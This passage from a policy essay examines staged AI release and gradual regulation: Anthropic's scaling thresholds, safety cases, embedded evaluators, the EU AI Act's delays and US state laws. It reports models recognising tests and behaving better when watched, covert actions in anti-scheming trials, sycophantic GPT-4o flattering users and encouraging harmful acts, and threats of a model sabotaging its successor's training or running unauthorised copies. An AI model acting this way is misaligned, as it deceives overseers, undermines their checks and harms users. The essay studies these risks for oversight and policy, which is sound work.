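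| Working with access to sensitive systems and some capacity for sabotage | The model will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automating or dramatically speeding up the work of top research teams | Neither states, company insiders nor the model itself will cause a catastrophe |

For now, Anthropic assesses the fourth threshold only for AI research. The threshold is met if models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate and automation is a plausible main cause. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies the effective resources behind a model by 9, a year at double the rate multiplies them by 81.

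On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based its determination on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one was about a single model, while the announcement was about where the company's research is heading.

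A threshold based on expectations is the kind of leading indicator that Burton and McDermid found so hard to supply. It is useful here because some safeguards, such as security that can withstand a foreign intelligence service, take longer to build than a new model does. The drawback is that outsiders cannot reproduce an expectation as they could a test result. Anthropic also revised the definition in April and again in July 2026, saying it had proved difficult to put into practice. The company still declared the threshold met, but a limit is a weak commitment if the company it binds can change it twice in a year.

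Crossing a threshold also has looser consequences than it once did, and now mainly obliges Anthropic to explain itself. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. The February 2026 rewrite separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says the company cannot commit to the second list on its own. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects that this broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic still promises in some cases to delay a model that crosses the research threshold, for example when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model.

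### Safety cases without a fixed setting

That explanation is becoming a kind of safety case. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, acknowledge that such a case will often have to cover release to many users with open-ended purposes. In their invented example, the objective is a less than one in ten million chance per year of an event that kills a thousand people or more. By the arithmetic used for the shuttle, an operator would need about 30 million years without such an event to demonstrate that from experience.

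The example therefore relies on an "inability argument" that the model cannot cause such an event because it lacks the necessary abilities. Experts name the abilities that would matter, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen, and testers show that the model falls short of each. The argument can be used for a general-purpose system because it does not require anyone to foresee every conversation. The example allows for only a year of improvement from better prompts and tools, and a limited amount of further training, after which the developer has to write a new case.

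An inability argument works only while the model lacks the dangerous ability. After that, the developer has to argue that safeguards will hold or that the model will not use the ability, and Buhl and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to assure this reliably. A test can show that a model fails to design a pathogen, but tests can miss rare failures in how the model will behave across billions of conversations.

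In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticize frontier safety cases from the perspective of traditional safety engineering. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, not because its test flights didn't crash. Frontier safety cases mostly start when the model is finished and rest on nobody having found anything wrong with it. Feakins and colleagues want the case to begin before training, with choices such as removing material on weapons from the training data, and to continue until the model is retired. They also think the developer's organization matters more as models become more capable, since a careless company can undo any safeguard.

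Their criticism is fair, though a longer safety case would not give us the understanding of an AI model that engineers have of an engine. But a record of training decisions would let a reviewer ask why the developer ignored a warning, which final test scores do not.

### Assessors inside the companies

Reviewers need access before they can ask such questions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that dealt with automated research. It published a review and later an updated version, and expected Anthropic to change the public report accordingly (METR (2026)). METR found gaps in a safety case, as Burton and Herd intended reviewers to do, but the document it reviewed was still written by the company.

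In autumn 2026 the arrangement became closer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team would get "employee-like access", so that outsiders could come nearer to knowing what the company knows. Anthropic compares the assessors to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. It does not pay METR and cannot veto its reports, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms vary a good deal:

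| Assessor and company | Length and staff | Access | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Ongoing, six people | Roughly the tools that Anthropic's own risk team can use | Anthropic may remove certain categories of information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months, six people | Training, evaluations and internal use, within agreed rules | OpenAI may remove confidential information |
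| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models, selected internal tests and safety case documents | OpenAI may request removals, and nothing on internal-only models may appear |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether anyone would notice. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce will report which requests for further access OpenAI refused, and will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

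OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the pilots fall far short of that, because assessors cannot read the company's internal messages and may speak freely only with approved employees. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for such assessments yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but agrees that the company has not kept Altman's promise.

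A more basic objection applies to Anthropic's arrangement too. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small, its staff have close social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. Anthropic replies that it chooses evaluators who hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially. That addresses the concern about money but not the one about authority. METR can only publish its findings, while a bank examiner works for a regulator that can restrict the bank.

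Assessors are also limited in what they can publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that evidence had been removed. So an embedded assessor can prevent a repeat of the Cruise affair, in which officials judged a crash from half of the video, but the public still has to trust the assessor's account of any evidence that is withheld.

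### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI calls its approach "iterative deployment". In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Altman argued that releasing a series of gradually stronger systems gives people and institutions time to adapt, and avoids leaving developers with only one chance to get things right. The company also holds that real use reveals problems that tests miss. For example, in April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, because the updated model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts.

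The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one of them, a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to rate agreeable answers highly. The company's early assessment was that the new signals together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

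OpenAI had run all its usual checks. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, mostly in its tone. No test measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the testers' unease and went ahead with the new version.

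The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from users' feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

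This is mixed evidence for iterative deployment. Deployment revealed a fault that the tests had missed, and OpenAI reversed it far faster than any carmaker could recall a vehicle. But an earlier, smaller stage, the A/B test, had given the wrong result. It measured whether people liked the answers, and people like flattery, so testing ten times as many users would have given the same wrong result more precisely. A stage can reveal only faults that somebody has decided to look for, or that are so obvious that users complain.

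The company drew some of these conclusions itself. It added tests for sycophancy, planned an optional early trial for users who want to give detailed feedback, and said behavior problems could block a release even when the evidence is a tester's impression. In staged-release terms, it changed its default from widening access to holding it at the current stage when the evidence conflicts.

Reversing the update also restored only the previous version, which was not necessarily safe. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, had died by suicide two weeks before the update. In August 2025 his parents sued OpenAI, alleging that the earlier version of GPT-4o had encouraged him. OpenAI denies responsibility.

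### Models that recognize tests

The pedestrian detector behaves the same way on a test track as on the street, but a language model may behave differently when it is being tested. This is because the text of a test often reveals that it is a test, and the model's training data includes a lot of writing about how people test AI.

Needham and colleagues measured this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 data sets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to judge which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use 83 percent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92. Both the model and people did better on transcripts of agents carrying out tasks than on ordinary chats.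 This is a problem because developers most want reliable tests for agents.

Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI found that recognizing a test changes what a model does, in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen and colleagues, 2025). They gave OpenAI's o3 model more than 180 situations that tempted it to act covertly, for example by hiding relevant information from a user. Training against such behavior cut the rate of covert actions from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test, and when the researchers manipulated this awareness, they found that the more aware the model was, the less often it acted covertly. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model getting better at recognizing tests.

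Anthropic reported something similar for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. In about 13 percent of the transcripts from an automated audit, the model said it suspected it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal activity connected with such suspicions, it misbehaved somewhat more in some tests. In January 2026 Apollo Research examined early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo saw no flagrant misbehavior, but these versions talked about testing so much that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model from the results without substantial further experiments.

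A clean test result can provide much less confidence if the model may have recognized the tests. Suppose assessors think there is a 10 percent chance that a model has some dangerous tendency, and that their tests would expose it 95 percent of the time if the model could not recognize them. A clean result would then lower that chance from 10 percent to about 0.6 percent. But if there is an 80 percent chance that the model would recognize the tests and behave well throughout them, a clean result would lower it only to 8.3 percent.

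A partial remedy is to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Hua and colleagues trained a model to write code in one style during tests and another in real use. When they adjusted its internal activity to suppress its recognition of tests, it wrote in the real-use style, even with an obvious clue that it was being tested. The harmless difference in style let them check that the method worked. With a real model, nobody knows beforehand how its behavior would differ, so success in the artificial case is encouraging but does not validate the method for the dangerous one.

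Test recognition strengthens the argument for stages in one respect, because staged release lets a developer compare test results with records of real use. If a model behaves noticeably worse with its first thousand users than it did in testing, the developer has learned something that more testing of the same kind would not have shown. This helps with faults that a thousand users can safely encounter, but relying on it for the dangers behind the capability thresholds would mean waiting for the first disaster.

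### Whether weak models predict strong ones

It is also unclear whether a model's good behavior is evidence that its successor will be safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that, for the most important danger, it is not. Developers train a model until its outputs score well, they point out, but do not choose, and cannot read, the aims that produce those outputs. Many different aims would lead to the same good behavior in a model too weak to gain anything by behaving badly. A much more capable model would have options that the weaker one lacked, and its aims might then diverge from what people want. Developers can test their methods only on models that could not overpower humanity, but the methods have to work on the first one that could. If they fail on that model, nobody will be able to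 run another stage.

In terms of the shuttle calculations, Yudkowsky and Soares hold that all the kilometers so far were driven by day and the next stage is at night, so *n* is zero. Smaller steps alone do not help, because nobody knows which step will be the first at night.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of language models on human feedback, gave an influential reply to an earlier version of the argument in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts that people have to get the critical attempt right, but thinks they can learn useful things beforehand, since researchers can provoke deception and similar failures in weaker models and study what prevents them. OpenAI took a related position in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025). It says it was so cautious with GPT-2 because it then expected a sudden jump to very powerful AI. It now expects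 a continuous series of systems, and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one.

Who is right depends on whether dangerous behavior appears in a mild form before a severe one. Test recognition is evidence that it sometimes does, since researchers noticed and measured this ability in models that could do little harm with it, much as Christiano would predict. But the same discovery makes good behavior in later tests less informative, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares. And a warning in a weak model is useful only if developers have time to act on it before the next generation arrives, which is harder when AI is speeding up the research.

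Even if Yudkowsky and Soares are too pessimistic, a developer whose new model has a dangerous ability that its earlier models lacked needs new evidence about that ability, just as the shuttle's operator needs new evidence for an evening service.

### Harm before release and after withdrawal

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) disputes staged release's assumption that danger begins when outsiders get access. A model working inside an AI company could run copies of itself without permission, or tamper with the training of its successor, long before the public sees it. The risk then depends as much on the company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether its monitoring covers every use. Apollo's main example is an attack by an OpenAI system on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The problem arose well before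 the stage at which outsiders usually test a model, so a test of the finished version could not have caught it.

Internal use is therefore a separate stage that needs its own limits, evidence and reviewers. METR tried to supply some of this in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between February 16 and March 16, 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, so that METR could assess the risk from AI agents working inside the company (METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*). METR intends such assessments to recur periodically instead of waiting for a release. This schedule suits the risk better, because a company can use a model internally for months and never release it. Training is harder to divide into stages, since a model can acquire an ability between two inspections.

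Some harms, by contrast, outlast the model's withdrawal. OpenAI's return to the old version of GPT-4o could not undo the effects on a user who had stopped taking medication on the new version's advice. If a model helps somebody make a pathogen, switching off the model afterwards does not remove the pathogen. And if thieves copy a model, or its developer publishes it for download, nobody can switch off all the copies. The outer loop of learning and correction does not exist for these harms, so each first step has to be safe on the evidence available before it. Anthropic's weapons thresholds accordingly call for a strong argument about theft and misuse that does not depend on seeing an attack first.

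### Comparing a model with its competitors

A developer can also defend a release by showing that its marginal risk is small, meaning that it adds little to the risk from models already in use. If three rival models will answer a dangerous question, a fourth that answers it changes little. The strongest reason for this approach comes from Anthropic, which argues that if one careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier.

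The objection is that a series of releases could each add little risk but together add a great deal. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warned of this. Suppose every company accepts a model only if it raises the total risk by no more than 10 percent. After ten releases, the total could reach 2.6 times its original level without any company breaking its rule. This is the same problem as the shuttle's ten acceptable updates, but it is harder to stop because the releases are spread over several firms and no single firm is responsible for the baseline. The baseline will also include risk from a company's own earlier releases, which the company can then cite as a reason to accept more.

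Anthropic has adopted some protections for cases where it relies on marginal risk while the industry's overall risk is high. It must publish an analysis of its competitors, explain the benefits of going ahead, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major part in the decision, the board and a separate trust that oversees the company must approve. Anthropic also promises to say when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) likewise allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announced the change and kept its own protections stronger than the rival's.

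These rules make creep visible but don't stop it. A ceiling on total risk that binds every developer would be the equivalent of the shuttle's limit on cumulative change. No company can set one alone, as Anthropic acknowledges when it calls for third parties to govern the whole industry.

### What a small release can reveal

Suppose a model does serious harm to one user in 100,000 each month. A trial with 10,000 users has less than a 10 percent chance of producing even one case in a month. A trial with a million would produce about ten, which is enough to notice if somebody is looking, and far fewer than the 5,000 a month that would follow at 500 million users. For harms of this kind a middle-sized stage is valuable, and developers who go from a few thousand users to everyone in two days give it up. Other harms respond differently to the size and length of a stage:

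| Kind of harm | What a monitored stage can do |
|---|---|
| Common faults, such as flattery or invented facts | Reveal them within days, if someone measures them |
| Rare injuries to individual users | Reveal them once the stage is large enough |
| Slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot | Reveal them only if the stage lasts for months and researchers follow the same users |
| Effects of mass use, such as millions of people acting on the same bad advice | Show that the advice is bad, but not what happens when everyone follows it |
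| Help with a weapon that could kill thousands | Limit who gets access, but not teach by trial and error |
| Sabotage during training or internal use | Nothing, unless the stages begin inside the company |
| Behavior that appears only in a more capable model | Possibly give an early warning, but no assurance |

Staged release is difficult for a general-purpose model because one release can belong to every row at once. A developer can run a good trial of the model's politeness and learn nothing about how useful it would be to a poisoner, yet the trial's success may still make the wider release look safe. An approval therefore has to state which of these harms the stage has tested and which are covered only by the developer's earlier safety case.

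## Phasing in legal duties

Whether a developer has to state such things to anyone depends on the law, and lawmakers have mostly introduced duties for AI gradually. These phase-ins usually run in the opposite direction from a gradual rollout. Staged approval starts the shuttle with tight restrictions and lets its operator earn looser ones, while a phase-in starts operators with few duties and adds more on set dates. If an act requires accident reports from its second year and safety cases from its third, the shuttles can run without either in the first year, when people know least about them.

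Burton's argument therefore does not justify such an act. Every step of it, from complexity to staged use, is compatible with having full reporting, an outside review and a power to stop the shuttle in place from the first day. If anything, the argument favors those duties, because the outer loop depends on evidence that operators have little reason to share voluntarily.

### What a phase-in has to assume

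Defenders of a phase-in need further premises, and each of them supports a delay for some duties only.

One reason to phase in legal duties is that regulators learn too. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU AI Act, argues that experience with the parts already in force can inform the parts still to come. This is a reason to postpone duties whose content officials still have to work out, such as how to test a hiring program for bias. It is not a reason to postpone accident reports, because officials learn from them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Office briefed an advisory forum in November 2026 on AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. Such briefings can contain less if companies have to report less.

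Standards also take time to develop. In the EU, a company that follows a "harmonised standard", a technical standard the EU has recognized, counts as complying with the matching parts of the Act. Without one, a company can usually still comply, but it has to make its own case that it does, like the manufacturer in Burton and McDermid's white paper whose vehicle no standard covers. This costs more, and two officials may judge the same evidence differently.

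Companies also need time to comply. Suppose 600 products on sale require an outside assessment and the country's assessors can complete 20 a month. The last company in the queue would wait two and a half years, and if the law applied at once, safe products would leave the market along with dangerous ones. This supports a transition period for products already on sale, but not for new ones, because a company can finish its safety case before it starts selling.

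Phasing in a legal duty assumes that the harm done in the meantime is tolerable, which is the premise people state least often. Suppose a country has 10 shuttles in the first year, 30 in the second and 90 in the third, and requires safety cases from the third. About 31 percent of the driving in those three years is done without a safety case. That may be acceptable if each shuttle adds a little risk and the fleet is growing quickly, since the law will still cover most of the driving. A delay is much harder to accept when a single early system could cause the danger, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon.

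### Four ways to stage a law

Set dates are only one way to make a law gradual:

| Design | Example for shuttles | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Duties start on set dates | Every operator needs a safety case from January 2028 | The date comes too late for some dangers, or before anyone is ready |
| Duties rise with risk or scale | An operator with more than 100 shuttles pays for an outside audit | Operators stop at 99, or a small one runs the most dangerous shuttle |
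| Events or abilities trigger duties | A serious collision, or a new ability to drive at night, brings in outside reviewers | Nobody notices the trigger, or the company does not report it |
| Duties relax as evidence accumulates | After two good years, the operator may drop the attendant | The evidence goes out of date and officials are reluctant to tighten the rules again |

Burton's argument best supports the last design, but he and his co-authors would relax only the restrictions on use. The duty to keep collecting evidence would last as long as the system runs. A law built on their argument might therefore let the shuttle run without its attendant, but it would always require the operator to keep checking the records.

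Triggers have almost as much support, because the outer loop tightens through them. The case for graduated obligations is more indirect. Burton and McDermid's idea of task complexity implies stricter requirements for a pedestrian detector than for a speed-limit warning. They also expect regulators to adjust risk targets as use grows, since an hourly failure rate that is tolerable for ten vehicles may not be tolerable for ten thousand.

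The argument does not support set dates in themselves, because a date arrives regardless of what the evidence shows. The case for them has to rest on the premises about regulators, standards and companies, all of which the EU has tested.

### The EU AI Act's moving dates

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI, places heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, requires openness about some others and leaves the rest alone. A system can be high-risk because its use is on a list, as hiring and credit scoring are, or because it is a safety component of a regulated product such as a medical device. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties were to arrive over the following three years. The 2026 amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed several of the dates:

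| Duty | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on the most harmful uses | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | August 2, 2025, with fines a year later | Unchanged |
| Duties for listed high-risk uses | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
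| Ban on AI that makes realistic sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |

The legislators said they postponed the duties mainly because the standards, national authorities and assessment arrangements were late. They argued that applying the duties on time would have raised costs too much. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 for delivery by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. They published the first harmonised standard, on how AI companies should manage quality, in October 2026. The others were still in preparation.

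None of these reasons is evidence that hiring programs or medical AI turned out safer than people had feared. In the shuttle example, the town has let the operator run without a safety case for another 16 months because the inspectors have not finished their checklist. The delay may be unavoidable, but it gives the town no evidence that the street is safe.

The amendment came into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the high-risk duties would have applied. Companies that had waited came out ahead of those that had spent money early to prepare for August, and they will remember this when December 2027 approaches. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but is as unhappy with the delay as the Act's defenders are. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says that the EU only bought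 itself time.

In November 2025, the European Commission originally proposed that the high-risk duties start after standards or other support tools became available, and no later than the two dates now in the law. This would have tied the start of the duties to the reason for delaying them. It would also have left companies unsure when their duties would begin, and given members of standards committees, many of whom work for the companies concerned, some influence over the date. The committees' work is already hard to follow from outside. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness about how they write the AI standards. Fixed dates are cruder, but committees can't move them by working slowly, because changing them takes a new law, as it did in July.

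The EU can also move quickly. Its new ban on sexual images applies less than five months after legislators signed the amendment. A company does not need a technical standard to understand that it may not sell an app for undressing people in photographs, although providers of general image generators do have to work out which safeguards are "reasonable and adequate". The length of a phase-in should depend on how clear the duty is, and a single date for a whole chapter of a law does not allow for differences in clarity between duties.

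### Two state laws and a voluntary accord

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) bases a developer's duties on its training compute and revenue, and phases in almost none of them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and its main duties applied from January 1, 2026. A developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish a report when it releases the model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must alert an authority within 24 hours. A developer that also has more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it.

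Three months was enough largely because the big developers had already written such frameworks voluntarily. Making their promises binding was an easy way to start, but it meant that the companies chose most of the content. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of the revenue at which the heavier duties begin. By comparison, the amended EU law lets the AI Office charge a company up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day that it fails to comply with certain orders. For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, that is about $2.7 million a day.

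New York's RAISE Act follows California's model, with some stricter terms. In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul announced an agreement with the legislature under which the act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers will have to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

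Both laws combine graduated obligations with duties that an incident triggers. They are closer to supervision during use than to staged approval, because developers don't have to wait for an official's approval before a release and can't earn lighter duties through a good record. From Burton's point of view, the laws are still valuable because they require evidence from the start and leave decisions about how to use it for later.

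The White House Accord of September 29, 2026, has dates but no legal force. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of its terms as "police yourselves". The accord itself set no deadlines, but in early December the six signatories, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

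- By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

These steps took about as many months as the EU's standards have taken years, but they are easy to complete without making anything safer. The auditors arrive a month before the standards they might audit against, and the companies write those standards themselves. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company could meet every deadline and still have nothing to show the public by the following summer. The accord is a reasonable first stage, provided a second stage examines what the auditors found, though nobody is obliged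 to hold one.

### Britain's incrementalism

Britain has so far avoided a general AI law. In a 2023 white paper, the government asked existing regulators, such as those for medicines and finance, to apply five common principles in their own fields. Gikay (2024), in *Risks, innovation, and adaptability in the UK's incrementalism*, defends this approach against the EU's. He argues that the AI Act sorts systems into fixed categories, which overregulates some uses and underregulates others, and that the EU chose this method mainly to stay consistent with its existing product-safety laws. He says regulators should also consider how often a feared harm actually occurs, because technical and organizational safeguards may keep it rare. He wants Britain to adopt a general principle for judging risk in context and to let its rules develop field by field.

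Gikay's advice is "incremental" only in the legal sense. A sector regulator could follow it and still approve a medical program for the whole country in one step.

Events since 2024 have partly supported him. The EU rewrote the timetable for high-risk systems before most of those duties had applied, and for machinery it adopted what the amendment calls "a sectoral approach". The Commission will write AI requirements into the machinery rules, and most of the AI Act will not apply to machines directly. Legislators also had to redefine "safety component", because the old wording could have covered systems that only make a product more convenient.

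His approach fits frontier models less well. A hospital, a bank and a school may all use the same model, and if it has a hidden fault, each one's regulator sees a few odd incidents and nobody sees the pattern. No sector regulator is clearly responsible for what happens inside the developer's offices either. Gikay's question about how often harm occurs works for credit scoring, where harm is frequent enough to count, but for a disaster that has never happened, the count stays at zero until it's too late to be useful. A sensible division would leave particular uses to the sector regulators and make one authority responsible for the underlying models. The EU has partly done this by giving its AI Office sole charge of general-purpose models.

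### How far the law falls behind

Critics of gradual regulation say that it can't keep up with AI progress. Results on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, illustrate how fast that progress can be. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every game and the best AI models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models, and 70.3 percent with the standard one.

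| Process | Start and end | Months |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from proposal to full effect | April 2021 to August 2028 | 87 |
| First EU standard for the Act, from request to publication | May 2023 to October 2026 | 41 |
| EU amendment that postponed the high-risk duties | November 2025 to July 2026 | 8 |
| ARC-AGI-3, from under 1 percent to 100 percent | March 2026 to November 2026 | 8 |
| SB 53, from signature to first duties | September 2025 to January 2026 | 3 |
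| White House Accord, from signature to first deadlines | September 2026 to December 2026 | 3 |

AI models went from failing a test to mastering it in about the time the EU needed to change some dates, and the pace may be rising. In the November 2026 assessment from which Anthropic removed much of the evidence, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. If that rate lasted, the 41 months that the first standard took would bring as much progress as almost seven years at the earlier rate. The estimate covers one company and one kind of task, and nobody knows how long the acceleration will continue, but a standard that takes 41 months would stay current only if the estimate were badly wrong.

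A puzzle score is a poor measure of danger, and some laws become outdated faster than others. A duty to report a serious incident within 15 days works the same whether a model fails ARC-AGI-3 or masters it. A rule that requires extra safeguards once a model passes a particular test could go from covering no models to covering all of them within a year, and would then no longer help officials identify the dangerous ones. The objection is therefore strong against detailed technical rules and fairly weak against duties to disclose, keep records and allow inspections. It is also stronger against phased-in laws than against laws that apply at once, because a phased-in duty has more time to become outdated before it takes effect.

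Slow lawmaking leaves room for corrections. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. Parliament and the member states added one after ChatGPT appeared and before the Act passed. But European Parliament Research notes that by October 2026 the Commission had not even requested standards for such models. Developers can follow a code of practice instead, though this does not give them the same legal presumption of compliance as following standards would.

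Staged approval can fall behind too, because developers may replace a model before its stage ends. A regulator can shorten the stages, accept weaker evidence, or make developers wait. Under Burton's argument, the regulator must make them wait whenever the evidence for the new model is too weak, even if the approved model falls far behind the frontier. A country that follows this argument should expect to get some useful systems late, and its companies will complain about competitors in other countries.

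### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people could change it easily but do not yet know which changes it needs. Once its harms are plain, so many jobs, factories and habits depend on it that change is slow and expensive. He recommended choosing technologies and policies whose errors people can discover early and correct cheaply, since he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem.

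Staged approval follows that advice, because a shuttle service on three streets is easier to stop than a nationwide network. But a phase-in can make the dilemma worse if it keeps officials at a distance while designs are easy to change, and imposes the demanding duties only after companies have built their businesses around those designs. If reporting and inspection come first and detailed technical requirements come later, officials learn about the designs while they are still easy to change.

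Waiting for evidence can also become a way to avoid acting, as when the tobacco industry spent decades calling for more research while people went on dying from smoking. The AI researchers Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell raise this concern in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They agree that policy should rest on evidence, but object to demanding a lot of it before any regulation, because the existing evidence is not a fair sample of the risks. Companies decide what to disclose about their own systems, and researchers study harms that are easy to measure or have precedents more than harms that are diffuse or new. They propose regulating first to gather information, through measures such as model registration, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

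This seems right, and it removes much of the apparent conflict between learning and regulating. If legislators know too little about a risk, they have a reason to require reports on it. But a state can collect reports for years without anyone acting on them, and companies can cite the reporting as proof that somebody is in control. To prevent this, legislators could specify in advance what happens in response to the evidence, and what happens if none arrives. The EU could have required providers of high-risk systems to file their own safety cases from August 2026 until standards existed. Many of those cases would have been poor, but officials and standards committees could have learned from hundreds of real examples.

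### When rules lock in

A rule can outlast the reasons for it as easily as a detector can. Numerical thresholds go out of date fastest. California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two thirds each year. After three years, developers could match a model that once took 10²⁶ operations with about 3.7 × 10²⁴, below both thresholds. The thresholds would still cover the largest new models, but not smaller ones as capable as the models that first worried legislators.

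Exemptions last longer because somebody benefits from them. Under the amended AI Act, a company that lawfully sells even one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin may keep selling that type and model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, but there is no end date for systems sold to private customers.

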